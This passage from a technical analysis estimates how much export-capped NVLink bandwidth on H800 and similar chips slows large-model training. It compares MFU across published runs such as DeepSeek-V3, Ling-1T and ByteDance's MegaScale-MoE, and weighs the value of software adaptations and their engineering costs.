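The transfer times avoid this problem. With standard software and 64 chips, sending tokens to their experts and returning the results takes 17.9 milliseconds on H100s and 1.76 on GB200s, a tenth as long. If these all-to-all transfers take half of an H100's step, cutting their time to a tenth and changing nothing else would shrink the step to 55% of its length, so the penalty for the slower connections is about 80%. The penalty is about 55% if the transfers take 40% of the step, and about 120% if they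 take 60%. These are unadapted penalties, and Nvidia reports that optimized software reduces the exposed share on H100s to below 5%. They also combine two advantages of the GB200, whose link reaches nine times as many chips and has twice the bandwidth per chip.

Transfers between H100s slow down when data has to leave the server. Going from 8 to 16 chips increases the data each chip sends by only about 7%, but on H100s the time to send tokens to their experts rises from 1.3 to 5.8 milliseconds. On GB200s it barely changes. The test measures only transfer time, though, and a training step might overlap part of the transfer with computation.

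Whole training runs are much harder to interpret. Nvidia's engineers trained Qwen3-235B, an MoE model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 256 chips of each type with 16-bit arithmetic. The GB200s processed 2.4 times as many tokens per second. For DeepSeek-V3 the factor was 2.8, but the two systems in that comparison also differed in number format, chip count (256 against 1,024) and the way they split the model. Neither factor can be divided into separate contributions from arithmetic, memory and links.

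### Comparing different chips

ByteDance's comparison has the same weakness. Jin and colleagues trained Mixtral 8x7B, a small MoE model, on 32 H800s, 32 A100s and 32 H20s, dividing the work the same way on each. MFU fell as the chips' arithmetic rate rose, so it was highest on the H20 and lowest on the H800. This held for both ByteDance's own software and Megatron-LM, though Megatron-LM had a lower MFU on every chip.

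The paper's explanation is that memory bandwidth hasn't kept up with arithmetic speed, which slows token routing and the experts' matrix multiplications. That is surely part of the reason, but the speeds of the scale-up links also follow the same order as the MFUs, with the H20's the fastest and the H800's the slowest. Relative to its arithmetic rate, the H800 has both the slowest memory and the slowest link of the three. Because all three specifications vary across the three chips, we can't tell from the test which one lowers the MFU. Runs on H100s would have helped, because only the link would differ from the H800.

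Another measurement in the paper provides an upper limit on the penalty. When ByteDance trained an internal MoE model on chips of the H100's generation, communication took 32% of the total time and 43.6% of the forward pass. If these chips were H800s, like those in most of the paper's tests, and all of this communication used the scale-up link, an H100 would complete it 2.25 times as fast and save 18% of the total time. The H800's penalty for that job would then be 22%, or less if any of the traffic used the network instead. Applying the forward-pass share to the total time would wrongly raise the limit to 32%.

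Testing the same chip in different clusters removes differences in arithmetic and memory. Patel and Nishball write that H100s in Google's a3-mega cloud service had an MFU 10% below the average for dense models of about 70 billion parameters and 15–20% below for MoE models of about Mixtral's size. Training would therefore take 11% longer for the dense models and 18–25% longer for the MoE models. A slow network should hurt MoE models more, but they don't identify the cause, and the service's software or host computers could also be responsible.

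Comparing the two clusters in *TRANSIT* does not isolate the effect of the scale-up link. Kim and colleagues list the NVLink bandwidth of their H100s as 300 GB/s per chip in one cluster and 900 GB/s in the other, but the first has four chips per server and the second has eight, and their connections to host memory also run at different speeds. The 300 GB/s may not even be a cap, because an H100 in a four-chip server can divide its 900 GB/s equally among its three neighbours, giving 300 GB/s to each.

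None of these experiments ran the same job on H100s and H800s, which would measure the effect of the scale-up cap most directly. Such a test would need the same network cards and software on both systems and more than one way of splitting the model. For a dense model with a width of 8,192 and no overlap, the hand calculation gives a penalty of 28% in tensor-parallel groups of eight but only 5% in groups of two. A test with only groups of eight would measure roughly the unadapted penalty, while groups of two might show a difference no larger than the unexplained 6–7% dip on Jülich's 32 chips. Detecting a difference that small would take repeated runs on both chips, preferably on several sets of servers.

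## Inferring the penalty from published training reports

Laboratories rarely publish controlled tests of capped chips, but many report how many tokens and chip-hours a training run used. Those figures are enough to calculate MFU, and comparing it with the MFU of a similar run on uncapped chips gives a rough estimate of the penalty. The method needs no hardware, but two published runs usually differ in far more than link speed.

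### From chip-hours to MFU

The calculation needs three published numbers and the chip's rated peak:

MFU = 6 × active parameters × tokens / (chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second)

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800-hours for pre-training. This implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 989 TFLOPS per chip, the cluster could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ in that time, so the MFU is 34.6%. This is below the 38.9% that Zhao and colleagues report because this operation count leaves out attention.

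When a report omits one of the inputs, readers tend to guess it. The table shows how some plausible mistakes would change the MFU estimate for DeepSeek-V3.

| Input | Value used | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training hours, as published | 2.664 million | 34.6% |
| Hours for all stages of training | 2.788 million | 33.1% |
| Hours guessed from "less than two months", taken as 60 days on 2,048 chips | 2.95 million | 31.3% |
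| Hours guessed from the $5.328 million cost, at $5.28 an hour instead of DeepSeek's $2 | 1.01 million | 91% |
| Total parameters instead of active ones | 671 billion | 628% |

The last two results are obviously wrong, but small errors do more harm because nobody notices them. If a comparable run on full chips reached an MFU of 38%, the penalty would be 10% with the published hours but 21% with the 60-day guess. If two inputs are each off by 10%, the combined error in the MFU can exceed 20%.

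Even the number of chips can be ambiguous. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes training a 505-billion-parameter MoE model on 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C cards, each of which the software treats as two chips. The paper reports 67.43 TFLOPS per half-card and an MFU of 19.1%, which implies a peak of about 353 TFLOPS per half-card. Mistaking that for the peak of a whole card would double the calculated MFU to about 38%.

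A chip-hour figure is also useless if someone calculated it from an assumed MFU. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models, which implies 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. An outsider who assumes an MFU of 35% on H800s will estimate 7.8 million chip-hours. Calculating MFU from that estimate gives 35% again, regardless of which chips DeepSeek used or how efficiently they ran.

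### Runs on full and capped chips

To apply one definition to all runs, the next table counts six operations per active parameter and leaves out attention, which reports count in different ways. It always divides by the 16-bit peak, even for runs that used a smaller number format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a paper on 4-bit training, also uses the 16-bit peak and describes the result as a measure of effective throughput rather than how busy the arithmetic units are.

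The time in the formula must be elapsed time. *CCL-Bench 1.0* uses elapsed time for GPUs, but for TPUs it counts only the time a chip spends on the operations in question. This excludes time spent waiting for data, so a slow link would barely affect the TPU figure.

The H800 run in the table is DeepSeek's own. The other DeepSeek-V3 runs and Qwen3-235B are Nvidia's benchmarks from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. Meta's range for Llama 3.1 comes from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*. *Mecellem Models* (2026) covers a small Qwen3 model that researchers trained further on Turkish text. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) covers Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model from Ant Group's Ling team. Ling-1T's published MFU of 31.4% may include attention, so the table gives a range. The Ling-Plus figure is calculated from costs, as explained below.

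| Run | Chips | Scale-up link | Type and active parameters | Precision | Tokens per second per chip | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Up to 16,384 H100 | Full | Dense, 405 billion | 16-bit | 155–175 | 38–43% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Turkish | 400 H100 | Full | Dense, 1.7 billion | 16-bit | 18,400 | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B, benchmark | 256 H100 | Full | MoE, 22 billion | 16-bit | 2,132 | 28.5% |
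| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 1,024 H100 | Full | MoE, 37 billion | FP8 | 1,412 | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, benchmark | 256 GB200 | Full | MoE, 37 billion | FP8 | 4,020 | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | Capped | MoE, 37 billion | FP8 | 1,542 | 34.6% |
| Ling-1T | 2,016 "Hopper" | Unclear | MoE, 51 billion | FP8 | 920–1,015 | 28–31% |
| Ling-Plus, from costs | H100 or H800 | Unclear | MoE, 28.8 billion | — | 1,200 | 21% |
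| 505B model | 384 Ascend 910C | No full version | MoE, at most 20 billion | 16-bit | 1,100 | At most 19% |

A low MFU is not a sign of a capped link. The small Qwen3 model reached 19% on uncapped H100s, about the same as the Ascend run. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which counts operations in almost the same way, gives 21% for steady running on Nvidia's newer B300. The only run known to have used a capped link had a higher MFU than any of the MoE runs on H100s.

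Uneven tuning can distort a comparison between laboratories as badly as it can distort a controlled test. For example, the Ling team raised Ling-1T's MFU from 16.9% to 31.4% on the same 2,016 GPUs, an 86% gain in throughput.

The breakdown of step time in *HyperParallel-FSDP* is more informative than its MFU. Exposed communication took 31.4% of each step, mostly for sending tokens to their experts (19.5% of the step) and for the optimizer (7.8%). Removing all of it would shorten the step to 68.6% of its length, so slow connections made each step at most 46% longer than it would have been with infinitely fast ones. The Ascend 910C has no version with faster links, so there is no natural unrestricted chip to compare it with.

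Other reports show that Ascend clusters can complete very large jobs. China Telecom and Huawei's *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes models with 105 billion to over a trillion parameters, trained on Ascend from start to finish. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4 models on an Ascend system. Completing a job is weak evidence about speed, because a large enough cluster can finish on time even at a poor MFU. Further training of a finished model is also a different workload from pre-training.

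### Why dense and MoE runs don't compare

Dividing Llama 3.1's 38–43% by the H800 run's 34.6% gives an apparent penalty of 10–24%. But DeepSeek-V3 reached only 31.7% on full H100s in Nvidia's benchmark, so the difference between the Llama and DeepSeek runs may have nothing to do with the H800's slower link.

A dense model uses every parameter on every token, so memory and computation grow together. But DeepSeek-V3 stores about 18 parameters for each one it uses on a given token. Engineers must spread the model over enough chips to hold all the parameters, yet each token requires only the computation of a 37-billion-parameter model. Small expert multiplications, uneven loads and launch delays would therefore lower the MFU even with a perfect link.

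The difference in precision biases the comparison the other way. Meta trained Llama in 16-bit arithmetic, while DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in FP8, which raises throughput and therefore MFU measured against the 16-bit peak. Nvidia's engineers trained DeepSeek-V3 22% faster in FP8 than in 16-bit on GB200s. If FP8 helped the H800 equally, DeepSeek's MFU of 34.6% would have been about 28% in 16-bit.

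The cap also affects the two kinds of model differently. With eight-way tensor parallelism, a chip training Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly 10,600 operations for each byte it sends. A chip training DeepSeek-V3 performs about 9,100 if a separate copy of each token's activations goes to every chosen expert. The ratios are similar, but the dense model's tensor-parallel traffic uses only the scale-up link. DeepSeek-V3's tokens cross the network once for each destination server, and the scale-up link then carries them to the other chips in that server. The network stage is slower than the scale-up stage even on an H800, so if the two stages overlap, a cap on the scale-up link delays Llama's transfers much more than DeepSeek-V3's.

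### DeepSeek-V3 on H800s and H100s

The closest published comparison holds the architecture fixed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and Nvidia later benchmarked the same architecture on H100s:

| | DeepSeek, H800 | Nvidia, H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Scale-up link, one direction | 200 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| Sequence length | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Sequences per step | 15,360 | 8,192 |
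| Tokens per chip per step | 30,720 | 32,768 |
| Precision | FP8, scaled in small blocks | FP8, scaled in small blocks |
| Chips sharing the experts | 64 | 64 |
| Tensor parallelism | None | 2-way, outside the experts |
| Routing of tokens | Learned | Forced to be even |
| Operations counted per token | 250 billion | 261 billion |
| Reported TFLOPS per chip | 385 | 368 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,542 | 1,412 |

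The number of sequences in DeepSeek's step follows from the step's 19.9-second duration and the 272.8 billion tokens processed per day. Dividing Nvidia's reported TFLOPS by its token rate gives the operations per token.

The H800 was 9% faster in this comparison, measured in tokens per second. By reported TFLOPS its lead is 5%, or 17% with DeepSeek's other published figure, 432 TFLOPS, which counts the whole attention matrix. Neither TFLOPS ratio is right, because the two companies counted operations differently. That difference doesn't affect tokens per second.

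Some of the remaining differences matter little. Both runs used the same sequence length and a similar FP8 method. DeepSeek used twice as many chips, which often lowers efficiency because each chip gets less work per step, but its larger batch kept the number of tokens per chip within 6% of Nvidia's.

**Routing.** Nvidia's engineers forced every expert to receive an equal share of tokens, which real training can't guarantee. Ling-1T's MFU was about 4% higher with a random router, which spreads tokens almost evenly, than with its real one (32.8% versus 31.4%). If even routing helped Nvidia's benchmark as much, the H800's lead on equal terms would be about 14%. Forced routing might also send tokens to more servers than DeepSeek's rules allow, which would slow the H100 run and offset some of that gain.

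**Tuning.** DeepSeek designed the model and its training software around the H800. Nvidia's engineers used the model as designed and reported the best settings they had found, which they said might not be optimal. They recomputed several parts of each layer to save memory, which reduces throughput. They also used DeepEP, a communication library that DeepSeek had written for its own cluster and released. The H100 run therefore benefited from some of DeepSeek's work to cope with the H800's limited bandwidth.

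A faster link can't by itself slow down training. If DeepSeek's software ran unchanged on H100s, it should process at least as many tokens per second as on H800s, so the H100's shortfall must come from software and settings. The H800's true penalty determines how large that shortfall is:

| True H800 penalty | Expected H100 speed with DeepSeek's software (tokens per second) | Lead over Nvidia's H100 result |
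|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,542 | 9% |
| 10% | 1,696 | 20% |
| 25% | 1,927 | 36% |
| 50% | 2,313 | 64% |

A 20% lead is plausible given how much the Ling team gained from tuning, but a 64% lead over Nvidia's own specialists, who were already using part of DeepSeek's software, is hard to believe. The comparison therefore makes a 50% penalty very unlikely for this model, but it can't distinguish between 0% and 10%.

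DeepSeek's timings allow a tighter estimate. Zhao and colleagues divide the 19.9-second step into phases. For 14.0 seconds, forward and backward passes run side by side, so one can compute while the other communicates. Chips run a forward or backward pass alone for 3.1 seconds and sit idle for 2.1 seconds. Weight gradients and the optimizer take the rest.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the overlap as nearly full. If the overlap is complete during the 14-second phase, a faster link could save time mainly in the 3.1 seconds of separate passes. Even if those passes consisted entirely of scale-up transfers, an H100 would cut 1.7 seconds from the step, for a penalty of 10%. If the idle time also shrank in proportion, because chips were waiting for each other's transfers, the penalty would be 17%. The real penalty should be well below both figures, since the separate passes include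 much computation and network traffic.

These limits apply when both chips run DeepSeek's software and settings. Engineers with H100s could choose settings that make more use of the fast link, so the fully adapted penalty might be somewhat higher.

### Ling-Plus and the cost of slower chips

Ant Group's Ling team trained Ling-Plus, an MoE model with 290 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of accelerator. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that a lower-specification system cut the estimated computing cost by about 20%. This saving is in yuan per token, so each lower-specification chip could still be much slower than a higher-specification one.

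The cost of a given amount of training depends on three numbers:

cost = operations needed × hourly price / (peak operations per hour × MFU)

The paper identifies the accelerators only as A to E. By their specifications, C resembles an A100 or A800, D an H100 or H800, and E an H20. The team estimates that training on a trillion tokens costs 6.35 million yuan on D. At 27.5 yuan per chip-hour, that is 231,000 chip-hours, which implies an MFU of 21%. The last column of the table below shows the MFU each accelerator would need to match the cheaper system's cost of 5.08 million yuan if the system used only that type.

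| Device | Peak (TFLOPS) | Yuan per hour | Yuan per 1,000 TFLOPS-hours at peak | MFU needed for 5.08 million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 7 | 18.9 | 18% |
| B | 120 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 35% |
| C | 312 | 10 | 32.1 | 30% |
| D | 989 | 27.5 | 27.8 | 26% |
| E | 147 | 5.64 | 38.4 | 36% |

Device A is the only one whose arithmetic costs less than D's. With an MFU of 18%, it would need 3.1 times as many chip-hours as D, but each hour costs about a quarter as much. The total cost would be 80% of D's, which matches the reported saving. To process a trillion tokens in ten days, Ant would need about 960 of device D or 3,020 of device A.

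The other three devices cost more per unit of peak arithmetic, so using them could save money only if they reached a much higher MFU than D's 21%. That is possible for chips with slow arithmetic, such as the H20. The cheaper system may also have combined several types of device.

The saving depends on prices, so it could disappear without any change in the technology. If the cheaper system consisted only of device A, a rise in A's price from 7 to 8.75 yuan an hour would eliminate the saving. The team also ranks A as the easiest of the five devices to obtain and D as the second hardest.

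Chip-hours also exclude engineering work. The Ling team had to make its software work on several platforms, and it found that minor precision errors could build up into significant differences in the results. For a single run, this extra work could cost more than the 1.27 million yuan saved per trillion tokens, though it may be cheap per model for a company that trains many.

Ling-Plus is good evidence that slower chips can train a competitive model at a reasonable price. It can't be used to estimate the bandwidth penalty, because the five accelerators also differ in arithmetic speed, memory capacity and price.

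### Which runs laboratories publish

Laboratories mostly publish runs that worked. A company whose capped cluster trained at half the expected speed has little reason to report it, and one that abandoned the attempt has even less. Published runs on capped chips therefore come disproportionately from teams that adapted well. Ling-1T shows how much this could matter, since a team that stopped at the untuned 16.9% would have needed almost twice as many chip-hours to train the same model.

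The bias makes the penalty look smaller than it is for a typical laboratory. It matters less when estimating what the best Chinese laboratories can achieve, because those are the teams that publish. Even then, the comparison needs equally good runs on unrestricted chips, and many of the strongest American laboratories reveal little about their training. Nvidia's benchmark is an imperfect substitute, because its forced routing makes it a speed test rather than a real training run.

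Reports also leave out much of the work of adapting to restricted bandwidth. DeepSeek states that its 2.788 million chip-hours exclude earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. That excluded research would include most of the work on adapting to slower links. A laboratory with unrestricted chips would have needed less of this work, so comparing only the final runs misses part of the penalty.

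Even the reported hours for the final run may be incomplete. DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 hours per trillion tokens, and its 2.664 million pre-training hours are exactly that rate times 14.8 trillion tokens. It may have calculated the total from a typical rate instead of adding up the hours used, which would leave out restarts and slow periods. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, such losses lowered average MFU by a seventh. The same loss would reduce DeepSeek's MFU from 34.6% to about 30%. DeepSeek probably lost less, since it reports never having to roll the model back to an earlier state.

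The published record also lacks H800 runs at the largest scale. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. The largest run on full chips in the table used eight times as many. Communication tends to become harder to overlap with computation as a job spreads over more chips, so an H800 penalty inferred from DeepSeek-V3 may be too low for a cluster of 16,000.

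## How much engineering adaptation recovers

DeepSeek-V3 trained faster per chip on DeepSeek's H800s than in Nvidia's benchmark on H100s, thanks to better software and settings. Such tuning can speed up training a great deal, but only some of the gain makes up for the H800's slower link, since the rest would have sped up an H100 too.

### What DeepSeek did on the H800

Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because it is inefficient over the H800's reduced link. The saving can be estimated roughly with the hand formula, assuming arithmetic at 70% of the 16-bit peak and no overlap between arithmetic and communication. Splitting only the attention part of each layer over eight chips would make a DeepSeek-V3 step about 34% longer on H800s and about 15% longer on H100s, so a laboratory with unrestricted chips also has a reason to avoid tensor parallelism.

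Holding whole attention layers and their activations on each chip takes more memory. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the engineers saved memory by recomputing some activations in the backward pass, storing others in FP8 and moving a running average of the weights to the host computers. They also divided the model into 16 pipeline stages, which adds idle time.

With the experts spread over eight servers, communication took about as long as computation, so the engineers wrote DualPipe, a schedule that runs the forward pass of one piece of the batch alongside the backward pass of another. It splits each pass into computing attention, sending tokens to the experts, running the experts and returning their results, so that one piece can compute while the other communicates. Communication and computation overlap for 14.0 seconds of each 19.9-second step. If they take equally long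 in that phase, running them one after the other would make the step 70% longer.

DualPipe also shortens the idle time by feeding the batch into the pipeline from both ends. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass and spends half its time on weight gradients, DeepSeek's formulas give a chip in a 16-stage pipeline an idle time of 45 forward passes under the usual schedule and 14 under DualPipe. An earlier schedule that also postpones the weight gradients cuts the idle time to 15, so almost all of the reduction was available without DualPipe. DualPipe also needs a second copy of the model's parameters, which takes roughly 3 GB per chip in 16-bit form, and a sixteenth more memory for activations.

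The engineers also reduced the data that chips exchange for the experts. The table below is a hand count for one token in one layer, summed over all four all-to-alls. It assumes that tokens go evenly to all experts and uses speeds reached in practice: 40 GB/s for the network, 160 GB/s for the H800's link and 370 GB/s for the H100's.

| What the chips send | Network time, either chip (µs) | H800 link time (µs) | H100 link time (µs) |
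|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit copy per expert | 10.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| One 16-bit copy per server | 6.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| One 16-bit copy per server, at most four servers | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| As above, but FP8 on the way to the experts | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

On the same basis, DeepSeek's whole step takes 10.6 microseconds, so the simplest scheme would have kept the network busy for almost all of that time. Without overlap, the final 3.8 microseconds of network time would add 36% to the step, about half the estimate from the 1:1 ratio. The count leaves out start-up delays and uneven loads, and DeepSeek's ratio may describe the traffic before some of these reductions.

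Sending one copy per server saves the most and leaves the model unchanged, but forwarding the copies multiplies the traffic on the scale-up link by eight.

The four-server limit does change the model. For each server, the router adds up the token's two highest expert scores. It picks the four servers with the highest totals, then the eight best experts on them. The limit saves another quarter of the network time. But without the limit, if every set of eight experts were equally likely, all eight would fall on four servers or fewer only about one time in six. So for most tokens, the limit rules out at least one expert the router would otherwise have picked.

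FP8 halves the data sent to the experts. The results come back in 16-bit form because they need more precision, so total traffic falls by a quarter. Zhao and colleagues also tried a logarithmic number format that was more accurate than FP8 at the same size, but dropped it because converting to and from it would have added 50–100% overhead to the transfers.

Finally, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processor cores, or 15%, for communication. These cores forward data between the network and the link, add up the experts' results and convert number formats. DeepSeek found that 20 were enough to use the full bandwidth of both connections. If arithmetic limits the speed of the 14.0-second overlapped phase, using all 132 cores for arithmetic could cut that phase to 11.9 seconds and shorten the step by 11%.

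Most of this effort deals with InfiniBand, which an H100 cluster would also use. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight 400-gigabit adapters in each server as compensation for the slower NVLink, but H100 servers usually have eight as well. In the last row of the table, the H800's NVLink finishes in half the time the network needs, so a faster NVLink would not shorten the transfer. Nvidia's H100 software also sets aside 20 cores. Of DeepSeek's measures, only avoiding tensor parallelism is mainly a response to the NVLink cap.

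Similar methods help on chips without NVLink. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* describes a scheme for Huawei's Ascend chips that gathers the data on each server, discards what the local experts don't need and redistributes the rest. With the experts shared among 16 chips, the scheme raised throughput by about 15% over a plain all-to-all.

### Speedups at ByteDance and Ant Group

ByteDance directly measured the effect of tuning on bandwidth-restricted chips. Jin and colleagues trained the company's 352-billion-parameter model on H800s with Nvidia's Megatron-LM and with their own system, MegaScale-MoE. They used the same batch size for both systems and chose the best way of splitting the job for each one.

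| H800s | Megatron-LM, days per trillion tokens | MegaScale-MoE, days per trillion tokens | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 76.6 | 42.4 | 1.81 |
| 480 | 38.4 | 23.2 | 1.65 |
| 720 | 26.9 | 15.6 | 1.72 |
| 960 | 21.2 | 12.0 | 1.77 |
| 1,440 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 1.88 |

MegaScale-MoE reached an MFU of 32.5% on 240 chips and 27.9% on 1,440. Dividing these figures by its speedups over Megatron-LM gives Megatron-LM an MFU of about 18% and 15%. The baseline was a fixed version of Megatron-LM chosen when the experiments began, so later improvements to Nvidia's software would narrow the gap.

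Much of the gain came from replacing tensor parallelism inside each server. For attention, MegaScale-MoE gives each chip part of every sequence instead of part of the weights. By Jin and colleagues' formula, this cuts attention traffic to 31% of the tensor-parallel volume for the 352-billion-parameter model. Keeping each expert whole on one chip, rather than slicing it across eight, cuts expert traffic to 38%. In tests of six models on a single server, the two changes together raised MFU by 15–33%. Breaking transfers into small tiles, so a calculation can start as soon as its first data arrives, shortened training steps by a further 7–13%.

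ByteDance also halved the gradient traffic by sending gradients in 16-bit instead of 32-bit form, a much milder change than synchronizing the copies of a model rarely. Training loss on a 7-billion-parameter model was almost identical with and without it.

The 1.88-fold speedup is too large to come only from recovering the bandwidth penalty. If transfers over the scale-up link took up half of each Megatron-LM step, with no overlap, moving to H100 links would have made the run 38% faster, but MegaScale-MoE made it 88% faster. The gains beyond the recovered penalty would also be available on an H100. In ByteDance's smaller test on three types of chip, MegaScale-MoE also beat Megatron-LM on A100s and H20s, which have no capped link. Its largest MFU gain in that test was a factor of 1.58.

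At Ant Group, most of the gain had little to do with bandwidth. *Every Activation Boosted* breaks down the improvement in Ling-1T's MFU on 2,016 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, the family that includes both the H100 and the H800:

| Change | MFU afterwards | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with FP8 | 16.9% | |
| Layers distributed more evenly over the pipeline | 23.8% | 41% |
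| DeepEP communication library within each server | 27.1% | 14% |
| Small calculations merged into larger ones | 29.4% | 8% |
| Less recomputation for the experts | 31.4% | 7% |

Even the DeepEP step mostly saved computation. The Ling team attributes a 2% speedup to reduced communication and 13% to the way the library merges operations. Better pipeline balancing would help on any chip.

The team also tried overlapping computation and communication, as DeepSeek had, but called the result a "bitter lesson" because training sped up very little. The method works best when many chips share the experts, but the whole group then has to wait for its busiest chip. Routing in the early layers was especially uneven, and the chips that held those layers tended to run out of memory. The team kept each group of Ling-1T's experts within one server, so there was no expert traffic on the network for the overlap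 to hide.

### Capped or full chip, standard or tuned software

Tuning reduces the penalty only if it speeds up the capped chip by more than it speeds up the full one. In terms of the unadapted and adapted penalties,

1 + adapted penalty = (1 + unadapted penalty) × (full chip's speedup / capped chip's speedup)

The following numbers are invented. A capped chip processes 500 tokens per second with standard software and 900 with tuned software, a speedup of 1.8. The full chip processes 650 with standard software, so the unadapted penalty is 30%. The adapted penalty depends on how much the full chip gains from its own tuning:

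| | Standard software | Tuned software | Speedup | Adapted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped chip | 500 | 900 | 1.80 | |
| Full chip, small gain | 650 | 990 | 1.52 | 10% |
| Full chip, equal gain | 650 | 1,170 | 1.80 | 30% |
| Full chip, large gain | 650 | 1,260 | 1.94 | 40% |

The capped chip's results are the same in all three cases, but its engineers have recovered two-thirds of the penalty in the first and none in the second, and the penalty has grown in the third.

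Tuning increases the penalty whenever it removes delays unrelated to the link. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a full chip's step consists of 20 milliseconds of exposed transfers and 80 of other work. With the H800's link, the transfers take 45 milliseconds, so the penalty is 25%. If better software halves the other work on both chips, the steps take 60 and 85 milliseconds, and the penalty rises to 42% even though both chips are faster. Ling-1T's better-balanced pipeline is this kind of improvement.

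Published results cover parts of the comparison for two different models. The figures below are in tokens per second per chip, and ByteDance's come from its runs on 1,440 chips.

| | Standard software | Tuned software |
|---|---|---|
| Capped chip (H800) | ByteDance's model: 518 | ByteDance's model: 978; DeepSeek-V3: 1,542 |
| Full chip (H100) | DeepSeek-V3: about 740–930, estimated | DeepSeek-V3: 1,412 |

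The estimate uses figures from Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, which reports that a standard all-to-all would take nearly 50% of DeepSeek-V3's step time on H100s. DeepEP brought this down to 30–40%, and overlapping communication with computation brought the exposed share below 5%. Cutting the exposed share from 50% to 5% makes training 1.9 times as fast if the calculations run at the same speed. However, reserving cores for communication slows the calculations. If everything outside the transfers lost 20% of its speed, which is probably too pessimistic, training would still be 1.5 times as fast.

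Better communication software alone can therefore make an uncapped chip 1.5 to 1.9 times faster, which is about the speedup ByteDance got on capped chips from all its changes. The models differ, so the ratio of the two speedups would not be a reliable measure of the penalty. But their similarity suggests that much of ByteDance's speedup would carry over to H100s.

No model has results for all four combinations of chip (H100 or H800) and software (standard or tuned). ByteDance's model has no H100 results. DeepSeek-V3 has no H800 result with standard software, and its two tuned results come from teams that put different amounts of work into the model. In the hand calculation, sending one copy per expert over the network gives a penalty of only about 1%. If the standard software works that way, DeepSeek had almost no link penalty to recover. If it uses eight-way tensor parallelism, the penalty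 before adaptation would be much larger, and so would the recovery. The recovered share therefore depends on the choice of standard software, which should be stated with any quoted figure.

### What the tuning costs

Adaptation takes a lot of engineers' time, which MFU doesn't measure. ByteDance's engineers worked out by hand the order of operations, which transfers to run at the same time and how many cores to give each. Jin and colleagues hope to automate this later. DeepSeek wrote parts of its communication software in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia chips. Some of the work fails, as with DeepSeek's logarithmic format and the Ling team's attempt at overlap.

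The Ling team also spent up to about 3% of its training resources testing software changes. Ling-1T trained on 20 trillion tokens at roughly 1,000 tokens per second per chip, so 3% would be around 170,000 chip-hours, or $340,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

The engineering effort saves money overall only if a laboratory does enough training. In a hypothetical case, 30 engineers who each cost $300,000 a year would cost $4.5 million for six months. If they made a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's 10% cheaper, they would save about $530,000 per run and need eight or nine runs to break even. ByteDance, which reports saving millions of GPU-hours with MegaScale-MoE, can spread the cost over much more training. Laboratories that adapt later also spend less if an earlier one has shared its work, as DeepSeek did with DeepEP.

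Only part of this engineering work is due to the bandwidth cap, since Nvidia's engineers did similar work for the uncapped H100, including a schedule modelled on DualPipe. No laboratory has published an estimate of how much of the work a team with full-bandwidth chips could have skipped.

Waiting for better software delays the start of a run, and the delay can exceed the time the software saves. On 1,440 H800s, MegaScale-MoE saves 7.3 days per trillion tokens over Megatron-LM, or 109 days on a run of 15 trillion. If writing the software takes six months and the run can't start without it, the model would be finished sooner with Megatron-LM. But teams can train other models in the meantime or improve the software during a run, as the Ling team did, so the delay is probably shorter.

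**Model design.** Slow links also restrict which models a laboratory can train efficiently. Jin and colleagues derive a condition for the experts' arithmetic in the forward pass to take longer than the transfers that feed it:

expert width > (2/3) × peak operations per second / bytes per second over the link

If arithmetic runs at its 16-bit peak, experts must be at least 1,470 wide on an H100's scale-up link, and 3,300 on an H800's, for their computation to take as long as their transfers. The experts in DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-1T are 2,048 wide, which is enough for the H100 but not for the H800. Over a 50 GB/s network the minimum is about 13,200, and the experts in ByteDance's model are 14,336 wide. The practical limits are lower because real arithmetic runs below its peak and attention can hide some of the transfers, but the ratio between the two chips' limits stays the same.

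Sending data to the experts in FP8 cuts the bandwidth needed to hide the transfers behind arithmetic by a quarter. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) works through the case of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose experts are 3,072 wide and perform 6,144 operations for every byte they receive or return. One GB/s of bandwidth can therefore hide the transfers for 6.1 TFLOPS of arithmetic. The H800's 200 GB/s is enough for about 1,230 TFLOPS, which is above the chip's 16-bit peak but below its FP8 peak of 1,978. The H100's 450 GB/s is enough for both peaks. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that merges the transfers and the experts' arithmetic into one continuous operation, so training can tolerate slower connections as long as arithmetic remains the bottleneck.

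The drawback of wider experts is that a model can activate fewer of them for the same amount of computation per token. In experiments on more than 300 models, the Ling team found that MoE models learn most efficiently with 8 to 12 active experts per token, while ByteDance's model uses three.

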